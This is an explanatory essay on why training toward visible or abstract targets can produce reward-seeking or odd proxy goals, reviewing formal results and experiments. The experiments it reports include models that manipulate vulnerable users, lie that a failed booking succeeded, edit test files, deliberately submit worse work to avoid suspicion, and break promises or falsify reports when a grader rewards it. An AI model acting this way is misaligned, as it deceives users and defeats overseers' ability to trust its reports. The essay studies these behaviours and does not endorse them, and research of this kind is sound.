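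The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalizes the robot's trouble with randomness. It assumes finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and no unreachable states. Reward may depend on the current step but not on the history before it. The set of policies must contain an open set, which means that it includes some policy together with every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in its action probabilities. Under these conditions, if two reward functions are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same value, they rank all the policies identically. (The paper's abstract leaves out this last possibility and says only that one of the two must be constant.)

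The reason is that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If two reward functions rank policies differently, some small change to a policy raises its value under one and lowers it under the other. An open set of policies contains every small enough change to its members, so that change is always available. The same holds among policies that score near the maximum on the proxy, because they include an open set too.

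Unhackable pairs of reward functions are easier to find when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues' second theorem is that, for any such set and any reward function, there is another reward function that is unhackable with respect to the first but neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem needs one more condition: the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on a single line. A set of two policies never meets this condition, because any two points lie on a line. The theorem fails for such a set because two reward functions that each rank one policy above the other are equivalent if their rankings match and hackable if they don't.

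Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward for a narrow task, treated as a proxy for people's broad values, will invariably be hackable when all policies are available. Almost any visible target a company might choose is similarly narrow compared with its purpose. But the theorem establishes only that a bad switch between policies exists, and they say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts reversals that nobody would worry about. If a dishwashing robot could earn a low score by solving climate change, its reward would count as hackable, but training would be very unlikely to find that policy.

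Showing that signal-gaming does happen, and not only that it could, requires following training over time. Moya and colleagues do this for an idealized, noise-free version of training on a fixed verifier. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The probability of a correct response is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while q rises from 0.1 to 0.3, average reward rises but correct responses fall from 45% to 42%. If q rises only to 0.2, correct responses increase to 48%. Reward rises while correctness falls exactly when, at some moment in training, the loss from a growing q outweighs the gain from a growing p.

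They trace the growth of q to two pressures. Accepted errors pull the policy towards themselves more strongly as their share grows. The second pressure, which they call leakage, is that the change that makes correct responses more likely than rejected ones may also make accepted errors more likely than correct ones. Leakage can be negative, for instance when learning to solve the problem properly makes a shortcut less likely, and it can then outweigh the first pressure, so a flawed verifier doesn't necessarily ruin a training run. However, the condition describes one moment in training, and whether it holds can change as the policy does.

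The three-feature example leaves out another way that ignoring a feature can cause harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model a world of limited resources in which a robot optimizes an objective that omits some of the attributes people care about. If the optimization settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. They also prove that people end up arbitrarily badly off if pushing the world too far in any direction makes it infeasible or undesirable and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

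One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Total utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. If the system optimizes only the sum of revenue and engagement quality, those two reach about 7.1 each and the others fall to 0, for a total of about 14.1. The system's weight on community well-being is exactly zero, and the damage comes from competition for resources. Any system that optimized this objective hard enough would do the same, whereas what happens to the baker under the improved raters depends on what c happens to be.

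### Goals that training data cannot tell apart

The freedom in c and the ambiguity in the CUDA example are both cases of what statisticians call partial identifiability, where even unlimited data leave more than one answer possible. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity remains when a learner infers a reward function from each kind of data. It treats a data source as a function f from reward functions to observations. If f(R1) = f(R2), no amount of data from that source can distinguish R1 from R2.

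Take the most generous case, in which the learner sees the exact total reward of every possible episode. Two freedoms remain. One is potential shaping, which adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here Φ attaches a number to each state, with 0 for starting states, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The change works like a refundable deposit. What a state adds on arrival it takes away on departure, so the total for the episode stays the same and so does the best policy. The other freedom is serious: the reward for any step that nobody can reach in the training environment may take any value at all. The weight c is free for the same reason.

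Comparisons between episodes leave almost the same ambiguity if raters make mistakes in the pattern that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Raters disagree more often about episodes that are closer in value, so the rate of disagreement reveals the size of the gap, whereas raters who never erred would reveal only the order. For scores given to single answers, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) notes that Bradley–Terry comparisons determine the scores up to an added constant. Comparisons alone are not enough if the model must also estimate how much opinion varies about each answer.

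Expert demonstrations leave more of the reward undetermined. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that in the standard model of a slightly random expert, behaviour determines a reward on states and actions only up to potential shaping, however rich the data. When the reward can also depend on what happens after an action, demonstrations leave a further ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to success or failure with even odds. A reward of 4 for either outcome and a reward of 10 for success and −2 for failure both average 4, so they produce the same behaviour. In a new environment where the action has a 10% chance of success, the averages become 4 and −0.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that, because of this ambiguity, the learned reward can have any average value for every action whose consequences have changed.

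Most of these sources leave only ambiguities that don't change the best policy in the training environment, so a learned reward can look flawless there. Skalse and colleagues conclude that in a new environment with very different states, the learned reward will mostly depend on the learning algorithm's inductive bias. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour (2025)* extends the problem from goals to beliefs. What an agent does in a new situation also depends on how it thinks the world works, and past behaviour may not reveal that either.

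### From reward functions to networks

These identifiability theorems describe a learner that infers a reward function from data, so applying them to a trained network takes some care. A reward model does roughly that, but the assistant itself need not. Reinforcement learning adjusts its behaviour directly and may give it habits that no compact reward function describes. In that case, "the learned goal" is shorthand for how the assistant acts, and c only summarises how it treats people's independence.

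The theorems also assume infinite data and raters who behave exactly as modeled, and real training has neither. A finite data set leaves more goals open, and training can keep a goal that the data contradict, as the shield-collecting agent showed. The hackability theorem applies to open sets of policies, which strictly speaking never occur in practice, because computers store weights at finite precision and a network can therefore produce only finitely many policies. This should give a developer little reassurance, since the result for finite sets guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists, not that the company's ratings are one.

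The largest gap is that the theorems don't establish how likely a network is to learn the intended goal when feedback is accurate, only that this goal is among those that fit the training data. Inductive bias might favour it heavily, for instance if a network trained on a lot of text about good advice already associates helping people with leaving them able to cope alone. In the three-feature example, c would then usually be positive, and improving the raters would usually lead to A. If c were as likely to be negative as positive, the same improvement would be equally likely to produce the best outcome for the baker or the worst.

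## Why visible targets might lead to signal-gaming, and the evidence

The first half of the hypothesis is that a near miss of a visible target tends to produce signal-gaming. The argument for it has three premises. First, a signal that records the target directly penalizes most goals that differ much from the target. Second, the goals that survive are close to the score in the chain of causes, such as the goal of impressing the rater. Third, those goals conflict with users' welfare wherever the assistant has an easier way to raise its score than helping.

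### Why distant goals lose points

If the company's target is welfare, training works against the assistant's habit of giving everyone a written plan only when a rater notices that someone needed something else. If the target is the score, every episode in which another answer would have outscored a plan is a contrast case, whether or not anyone notices.

Training can still fail to correct small gaps. If plans lower the assistant's score by half a point on one question in twenty, the average loss is 0.025 points per question, which may be too little to remove the habit, as with the shield-collecting agent. But a company that wants high scores can find such losses by sorting its training episodes by score. If it sees that plans do badly in messages about grief, it can add more such messages. A company that wants welfare can't search for losses this way because it has no record of welfare to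 sort by.

The choice of target also affects what a company can safely tell the assistant. A company that wants a score-seeker can explain the scoring in the training prompts, so that thinking about scores shapes the assistant's answers from the start. It would leave that explanation out if it wanted an assistant that sincerely cares about users. Two companies could therefore use identical ratings and end up with different assistants.

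Even a direct signal doesn't constrain features that never vary in training, such as the user's independence in the three-feature example. Varied training leaves fewer features unconstrained. If the company trains its assistant on advice, programming, translation and poetry, a preference for written plans fits the scores on advice and little else. A goal concerning the grader fits the scores on all four tasks, because each task has a grader. A different habit for each task would fit them too, so the argument is incomplete without a reason to expect the goal instead of the habits.

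### Goals that lie close to the score

An answer affects the assistant's future through a chain of events. A rater reads the answer, forms an impression and enters a number. Software uses the number to adjust the weights, which makes similar answers more likely. If the company likes the resulting assistant, the company releases it. An assistant could aim at any of these events. Because they usually happen together in training, few cases distinguish aiming at one from aiming at another.

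In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen (2026) classifies such motivations by the event they aim at. A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants high reward in the current episode, meaning the whole set of actions that share a reward. A return-on-the-action seeker wants only the reward that will reinforce its current action. In reinforcement learning that quantity is the return,

G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …,

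where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is again the discount on later rewards. A deployment-influence seeker wants to be the version that the company keeps and uses, even if that means giving up reward.

Training for language models usually gives a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, the return on every action then equals the reward for the episode, so a system that pursues one behaves the same as a system that pursues the other. The two systems can behave differently when rewards arrive at several points. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5, and the assistant can collect either 2 points and then 5, or 4 points and then 2. The first option gives the higher total for the episode (7 instead of 6), but the second gives the higher return on the opening action (5 instead of 4.5).

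Mallen excludes two other sources of high scores from this family. A schemer pursues scores only as a means to something that influence would bring, such as long-term power. A rote habit, such as hard-coding the answer to a faulty test, raises the score without any goal about scores.

The deployment-influence seeker is a problem for the hypothesis because its misbehaviour could lower the signal. If the company withdraws assistants whose ratings look suspiciously good, this one has a reason to keep its ratings down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos. A model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". One transcript can't show whether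 the model was protecting its score from a grader who would disqualify a cheat or protecting something beyond the score.

### When points are cheap

An AI that pursues something close to its score does little harm as long as helping the user is the easiest way to score well. Suppose an assistant divides its effort between research, which helps the user, and reassurance, which doesn't. With a user who checks the figures, each unit of research adds 0.6 points to the score and each unit of reassurance adds 0.2, so an assistant that seeks only a high score puts all its effort into research. With a user who wants to hear that all will be well, research adds 0.3 and reassurance adds 0.8, so the same assistant does no research. The harm should therefore be concentrated among the users whose approval is easiest to win.

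Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one set of conversations, users told the model about a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

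The researchers then reduced the share of users who would reward harmful encouragement. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions usually implied that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that hint. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no change in a model that behaved badly with so few people.

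In another set of conversations, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the failure. It learned to please users by claiming that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the first model stopped lying about bookings and learned to please users by talking them out of travelling instead, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

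These experiments show behaviour that raises the signal, but they don't establish a motive. A rule such as "encourage users who sound dependent" would produce the same selective advice as a desire for thumbs-up. When Williams and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces an answer, so this doesn't show that the model cared about users' welfare and had terrible judgement. The researchers suspect that training distorted the reasoning to fit the behaviour it rewarded. Their experiments involved no real users, and they describe one of their four settings as unrealistic.

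Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training made people approve of the work more often, although its correctness barely improved. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. For wrong answers about stories, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

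Later work casts doubt on these numbers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the story task were never given the story. Training also cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't have identified a correct answer, so persuasion was almost the only way to earn a high reward.

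Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model and the full text, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. They attribute the original result to the missing text. But when they cut the text again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and didn't fall as the reward increased, so the change of model or prompting also mattered. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, and they accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

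Both versions of the experiment fit the premise about easy points. Persuasive writing scores well when the reward model doesn't have access to the story, and correct answers score well when it does. But we can't tell from either version whether the trained model had any goal concerning its score.

The sycophantic GPT‑4o update that OpenAI withdrew is also evidence of behaviour. Training on users' ratings can make a model flatter users whether or not it has any concept of a rating.

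### Turner's objection

If habits can explain all of this behaviour, we may not need to suppose that trained systems want high scores. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward generally doesn't become a system's main goal. He describes reward as a quantity that the training procedure uses to strengthen whatever computations led to it, rather than a prize that the system receives.

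His main example is an AI that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a reward button. Its network is processing information about rubbish and arm movements when the button is pressed, so each press strengthens those computations. If the AI later discovers what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize it, because pressing the button would only make the AI more likely to press it again. If the AI cares about tidying up, it even has a reason to avoid the button, since a future self that cared about the button would not tidy up.

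Turner also argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that want reward. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but few people make that their aim. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent is rewarded for reaching the only red object in its world, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning will find the behaviour with the highest reward, but their conditions don't hold for an agent that never tries most of its options. Such an agent may never learn that behaviour, just as someone who never tries cocaine doesn't become addicted to it.

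The forum discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's counter-claim that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly. The advice assistant is trained with one of these methods, so his objection still applies here.

The objection is right about the mechanism, but its force depends on whether thinking about the grader ever helps cause a high-scoring answer. It can't in an AI that has no concept of reward. But a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about exams, customer ratings and AI training before it receives its first reward, and some of its answers may already depend on a guess about what the grader wants. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that he had not yet analysed the effect of starting from a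 language model.

A little algebra shows what happens next. Let p be the share of answers that come from reasoning about the grader, s₁ their average score, and s₀ the average score of the other answers. The overall average is

J = p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀.

Suppose training adjusts a number z that sets p through the S-shaped curve p = 1 / (1 + e^−z). The slope of J with respect to z, which determines how strongly training pushes z up or down, is

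p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₀).

If p is zero, as it is for the AI with no concept of reward, the slope is zero and training does not strengthen the tendency to reason about the grader. If p is 1% and reasoning about the grader earns an extra point, the slope is about 0.01. At 50% it is 0.25, about 25 times as steep, so the tendency grows slowly at first and then much faster. But if the assistant's ordinary habits already score as well, s₁ − s₀ is zero and so is the slope. Good habits can therefore prevent reward-seeking if they develop early enough.

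Turner asks why an AI working in a blue room should learn to think "this will lead to reward" any more than "this will lead to the wall being blue". One answer is that the AI meets a grader in every task but a blue wall in only some. If a tendency to think about graders helps in forty kinds of task, training on all forty strengthens it, whereas training strengthens a habit suited to people opening shops only in conversations with them. Turner grants that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce reward-based thinking in this way, but adds that it selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities.

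This reply gives a reason to think reward-seeking is possible, but not that it is likely. It also supports something weaker than what Turner calls a reward optimizer, which would reliably skip the task if it could get the reward anyway, rather than do the task unrewarded. A system that merely consults its beliefs about the grader might never make that choice. But it could still find ways to raise its score that it never encountered in training, which is all the first half of the hypothesis requires.

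### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for this kind of dependence on the grader. They define reward-seeking as a matter of degree. Ordinary tests can't measure reward-seeking, because serving the grader and serving the user lead to the same actions whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

Reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough either. On the researchers' tests for reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please them in 39–42%. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader prefers has another drawback, because the model may realize it is being tested. In one transcript, a model decided to follow users' preferences because it expected graders to reward that.

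The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further to predict the text of documents set in a world where a given belief was true. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI complying, so the model being trained couldn't simply copy the behaviour.

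Their first attempts changed beliefs about one party at a time, which caused a problem. If a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, it may conclude that users like them too and write them for the users' sake. The solution was to train two copies of the same model on opposite conflicts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. If R is the share of answers that contain some feature f, such as comprehensions, then

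grader gap = R(grader prefers f, user prefers not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, user prefers f).

A model that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always sides with the user has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero. To combine features with different starting rates, the researchers convert each rate R to log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), before subtracting. For example, a rise from 90% to 99% is only nine percentage points, but it raises the odds from 9:1 to 99:1.

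### Checking the measure

To check the method on models whose loyalties were already known, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favoured the party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's lean towards the grader, and note that training still moved the model towards users.

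Two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming problems with automatic tests provided a more independent check. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The researchers measured how far each model's use of comprehensions followed the grader when the grader disagreed with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the cheating one. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood had separately reported that this training affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

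Passing tests was a visible target for Redwood's training signal, and after training on it, gpt-oss-120b was much more responsive to an unrelated preference of the grader. This is better evidence of a motive than the cheating itself. Separate habits don't readily explain it, because a habit of editing test files gives a model no reason to change how it builds lists, and the documents never mentioned the files.

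### The gap over a training run

Højmark and colleagues then examined four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They put the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional law in conflict, two at a time. Testing six pairs, three features of coding style and two directions of conflict required 36 separately trained copies of each checkpoint.

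The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. If o3 had only become better at absorbing documents, its responses to those parties should have changed too. The researchers also found that none of the other explanations they considered, such as longer reasoning, accounted for the rise. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a task involving a promise, but two of the other main sets of tasks gave mixed results.

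Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and leaders who demanded honesty, and the other set reversed these roles. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its programming task.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when they said the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
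|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gaps are about 0.7 and 4.2 in log-odds. The researchers found the same pattern in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as after it learned that the grader rewarded completion. Most of the change therefore came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty, which made the model far more honest. A reward-seeker can behave very well if it believes that good behaviour scores well, but its honesty then depends on that belief. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because their text about honesty made the subject more prominent.

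### What kind of motive

Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to showing a motive, because the researchers changed a belief about the grader and the behaviour changed too. Their definition deliberately includes both systems that value the grader's approval for its own sake and systems that use it to get something else, so the gap doesn't show whether a system is Mallen's reward-on-the-episode seeker or a schemer.

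It also doesn't show that o3's training produced Turner's reward optimizer. Breaking the promise still completed the programming task, and the code could work with either style, so the model never had to choose between reward and a finished task. One transcript in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, comes closer to testing that choice. A late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4. But a single answer can't show that a model reliably chooses reward over the task.

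Models' internal representations provide further evidence of motive. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. A model can be aware of a grader without acting on that awareness. In another model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so at least some of its success had depended on that representation.

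In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) taught a model what reward models prefer and found that it acted on what it had learned. They set out to build a model that exploits a reward model's biases, so their result shows that training can instil such a motive, but not how often it arises unintended. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents which had attacked an outside company during a test seemed mainly interested in how the test's scorer worked. METR inferred this motive from what the agents did and wrote.

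The belief-changing method also has weaknesses. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make it work, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model isn't a reward-seeker or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. Models sometimes didn't recall the new information during complex tasks. Training on the documents may also have altered more than the intended beliefs, and a more capable model might notice the alteration and hide its preferences. Differences between the documents could make one party seem more persuasive than another, although this can't explain a change between checkpoints trained on the same documents.

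The rise also comes from a single training run and was measured mostly on short programming tasks. It fits the expectation, in the essay on sculpting AGI desires, that continued training pushes a system towards its reward function. But the researchers had no comparable run in which developers aimed at an abstract target. The gap might have grown there too, in which case reinforcement learning would be the cause and the choice of target would matter less than hypothesized.

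## Why abstract targets might lead to idiosyncratic proxies, and the evidence

When a company wants its assistant to care about users' welfare, that target affects the scores only through what raters see and conclude. Many other goals would have produced the same answers to every training question and therefore the same scores, so inductive bias determines which one the assistant learns. If it learns a fondness for written plans, nothing in training corrects this, because only a difference in scores could do that. This is the argument for the second half of the hypothesis, that a near miss of an abstract target tends to produce an idiosyncratic proxy.

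### How much inductive bias has to settle

Suppose twenty yes-or-no questions describe everything important about how the assistant treats people, such as whether it lets a grieving man talk, or whether it sends someone to a doctor when that ends the conversation early. The training data determine the answers to twelve of these questions and don't cover the other eight. That leaves 2^8, or 256, goals with identical scores, and only one of them agrees with concern for welfare on all eight. Formal results on partial identifiability similarly show that many reward functions can fit the same data.

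If inductive bias favoured all 256 goals equally, the assistant would get half of the eight questions wrong on average. The inductive bias of real networks favours some goals over others, and most of the dispute about this half of the hypothesis is about which ones.

Testing the assistant in new situations may not settle the remaining questions, because each test gives only another rater's opinion, and the rater may overlook the same things the assistant does.

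The argument works best when raters correctly judge what they see but don't see enough. If raters keep making the same mistake, a company can aim at welfare and still get an AI that games the training signal.

### Squirrels, beavers and sweeteners

Inductive bias could pick a very strange goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this by analogy with evolution in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

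Natural selection resembles training in that it keeps whatever improves one result, the spread of an animal's genes. Squirrels that hid nuts survived more winters, so squirrels came to want to hide nuts. A squirrel could in principle want descendants and hide nuts as part of a plan, but it would have to understand winter, food and mating. Its ancestors had to survive before any of them could think that well, so selection produced a crude urge first. Beavers have a similarly crude urge to plug holes when they hear running water, and in experiments they ignored visible but silent leaks.

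Human tastes have a similar history. A liking for sugar led our ancestors to nutritious food, and evolution could produce a taste far more easily than a concept of nutrition. Once people learned to manufacture food, the tastiest foods were no longer the healthy ones. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Robin Hanson's review of the book, adds sucralose (a sweetener) and sex with contraception to the list of human likings that would have been very hard to predict from knowing how evolution works.

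AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* applies the analogy to an AI that has more power over its surroundings than it had in training. Such an AI might drug people to make them express happiness, which would be signal-gaming if its training had scored expressions of happiness. Or it might have an odd internal preference, and whatever best satisfied that preference might resemble human flourishing as little as sucralose resembles sugar.

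The analogy to evolution supports the claim that proxies can be odd, but it doesn't fit the hypothesis neatly. Selection acts directly on reproductive success, with no judge in between, so wanting descendants would count as a visible target. Yet selection produced animals that want nuts and sugar rather than ones that find ways to inflate the count of their descendants. This may be because early animals had no concept of descendants for selection to work with. If so, the kind of error depends on which concepts a system has when training begins, as well as on what the signal records.

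### Concepts that come before the ratings

Language models differ from squirrels in this respect, because they learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing before anyone rates their answers. By the end of this pretraining, they can use words such as "welfare" and "honesty" competently. In *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope argues that evolution couldn't reward ancestral humans for pursuing genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it, whereas AI systems learn about human values from what they read.

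An existing concept of welfare would settle all eight open questions at once. If a network can use that concept more easily than it can build eight separate habits, inductive bias will favour the one goal in 256 that the company wants.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human writing makes human concepts more prominent in an AI's thinking, but reply in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...* that this "doesn't help much". They compare it to asking a million typing monkeys for the first act of *Hamlet* instead of the complete works of Shakespeare, which improves the odds enormously but leaves them hopeless. The comparison works only if the odds start out astronomically low, which Pope disputes.

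*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* gives a more specific reason. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information and has to produce a whole brain. Looking friendly helped our ancestors survive, and genes for being a real friend were a compact way to make them look friendly. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a network, directly adjusts billions of weights. Those weights can hold many separate patterns of friendly-looking conversation, so there is less need for one disposition behind them all. An AI can also learn to predict what friendly people say without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

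Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent still has some bias towards simple solutions. The strength of that bias is an empirical question, which they address with arguments rather than measurements.

Another reply is that evolution is the wrong comparison. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to a breeder's work. A breeder who wants gentle dogs can provoke them and stop breeding from the ones that bite, whereas evolution could not select for attitudes to contraception before contraception existed. But breeders still select on the behavior they see, so gentleness with strangers' children is an abstract target for a breeder who never sees the dogs around such children.

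### Wentworth's window

A system with a concept of human values might come to pursue those values even if no one has measured them. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, explained how this could happen in *Alignment By Default* (2020).

Wentworth's argument begins with pretraining. Some concepts, which he calls natural abstractions, summarize everything about an object that matters at a distance. A tree's height matters to someone across the field, but the positions of its molecules don't. A system with limited capacity predicts the world better if it uses such summaries, and many networks do represent "tree" simply, sometimes in a single artificial neuron. A perfect simulation of every molecule would predict just as well without the concept, so predictive power alone doesn't guarantee that a system has it. Wentworth suspects that human values, like trees, have a messy origin but a compact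 summary, and he estimated about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of them.

The system is next trained on data about what people want, which are always a proxy for people's values. This is normally a problem, but Wentworth suggests that bad data might help. Suppose the ratings are so noisy that they fit real human values about as well as they fit the process raters use to produce them. The system already has a compact concept of human values, so using that concept is an easy way to score well. It would then use its model of human values as a proxy for the ratings, which the developers had collected as a proxy for human values.

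This works only if the data is good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal the rating process. He calls this a window and says it may not exist.

A toy calculation shows what the window depends on. Suppose three goals compete during training: welfare, written plans, and whatever raters will like. Pretraining gives welfare a head start of K to 1 over "whatever raters will like" and no head start over plans. Thirty training episodes resemble the widower's, and raters correctly prefer a patient conversation to a timetable. Each of these multiplies the odds of welfare against plans by some factor b. In another fifteen episodes, an answer fools the raters, and each of these multiplies the odds of "whatever raters will like" against welfare by b. The final odds are

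welfare : plans = b^30 : 1

welfare : whatever raters will like = K : b^15.

Noisier ratings carry less information, so b is closer to 1. With K = 1,000, the results are:

| Noise in the ratings | b | Welfare against plans | Welfare against whatever raters will like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | A billion to 1 | 1 to 33 |
| Medium | 1.1 | 17 to 1 | 239 to 1 |
| High | 1.01 | 1.3 to 1 | 861 to 1 |

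Clean ratings remove the assistant's preference for plans but also train it to predict its raters. Very noisy ratings barely distinguish welfare from plans. Only the middle row is well inside the window. Networks don't literally update odds this way, but the example shows how much the outcome depends on K.

The main objection to Wentworth's argument is that K is probably small. A system that predicts human writing well will also have concepts of what people say about values, probably a separate one for each of several groups. Ratings are things people say, so these concepts fit the ratings better than the concept of human values does. If K is 2, the middle row's second figure becomes about 1 to 2, and the assistant learns to predict its raters.

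Wentworth agrees with this objection, which is largely why his estimates are low. He put the chance of success by this route at 10–20%, given a simple representation of human values. Multiplying by the earlier 70% gives 7–14%, and his overall estimate was about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. These figures are his judgements from 2020, not measured frequencies. He thought most training objectives would be too poor to work, but that developers might find a usable one by trying many and keeping the AIs that seemed to behave well. He most expected this search to fail by selecting AIs for looking good.

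His argument also limits the second half of the hypothesis. A system trained toward an abstract target is likely to learn an idiosyncratic proxy when the ratings contain too little information, but when they contain too much, it is likely to learn to predict its judges' ratings instead.

### Carlsmith on strange motives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the evolutionary argument shortly before he joined Anthropic. His *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes the same point as Pope about pretraining, and adds that knowing what honesty means doesn't make a system honest. He claims only that having the concept early makes it more likely to shape what the system does.

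Carlsmith also complains that pessimists count the evidence selectively. They treat the erratic behaviour of Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot, as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't treat the scarcity of similar episodes as a sign that it is easy. Fairly basic training on human ratings has produced assistants that behave reasonably well in many situations that weren't in their training. If their motives were as alien as the evolutionary analogy suggests, he would have expected more trouble by now.

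When AI systems have deceived people or resisted shutdown in tests, their apparent aims have mostly been ones that people recognize, such as being helpful, finishing a task, playing a character or staying in operation. Carlsmith knew of no especially worrying case in which a system went rogue to pursue a truly strange goal, though he warned that this could change fast. The OpenAI agents that attacked an outside company in July 2026 aren't a clear exception, since METR inferred that they were interested in the test's scorer.

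Even so, Carlsmith finds it plausible that current systems' motives would look quite alien if we understood them. He describes some published examples of models' written reasoning about deception as creepy. He mainly disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what would follow. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, but people still rely on them because they are right often enough on the pictures they are given. An assistant whose reluctance to deceive rests on inhuman habits could likewise be safe in practice, as long as those habits produce the right behaviour wherever deception is possible.

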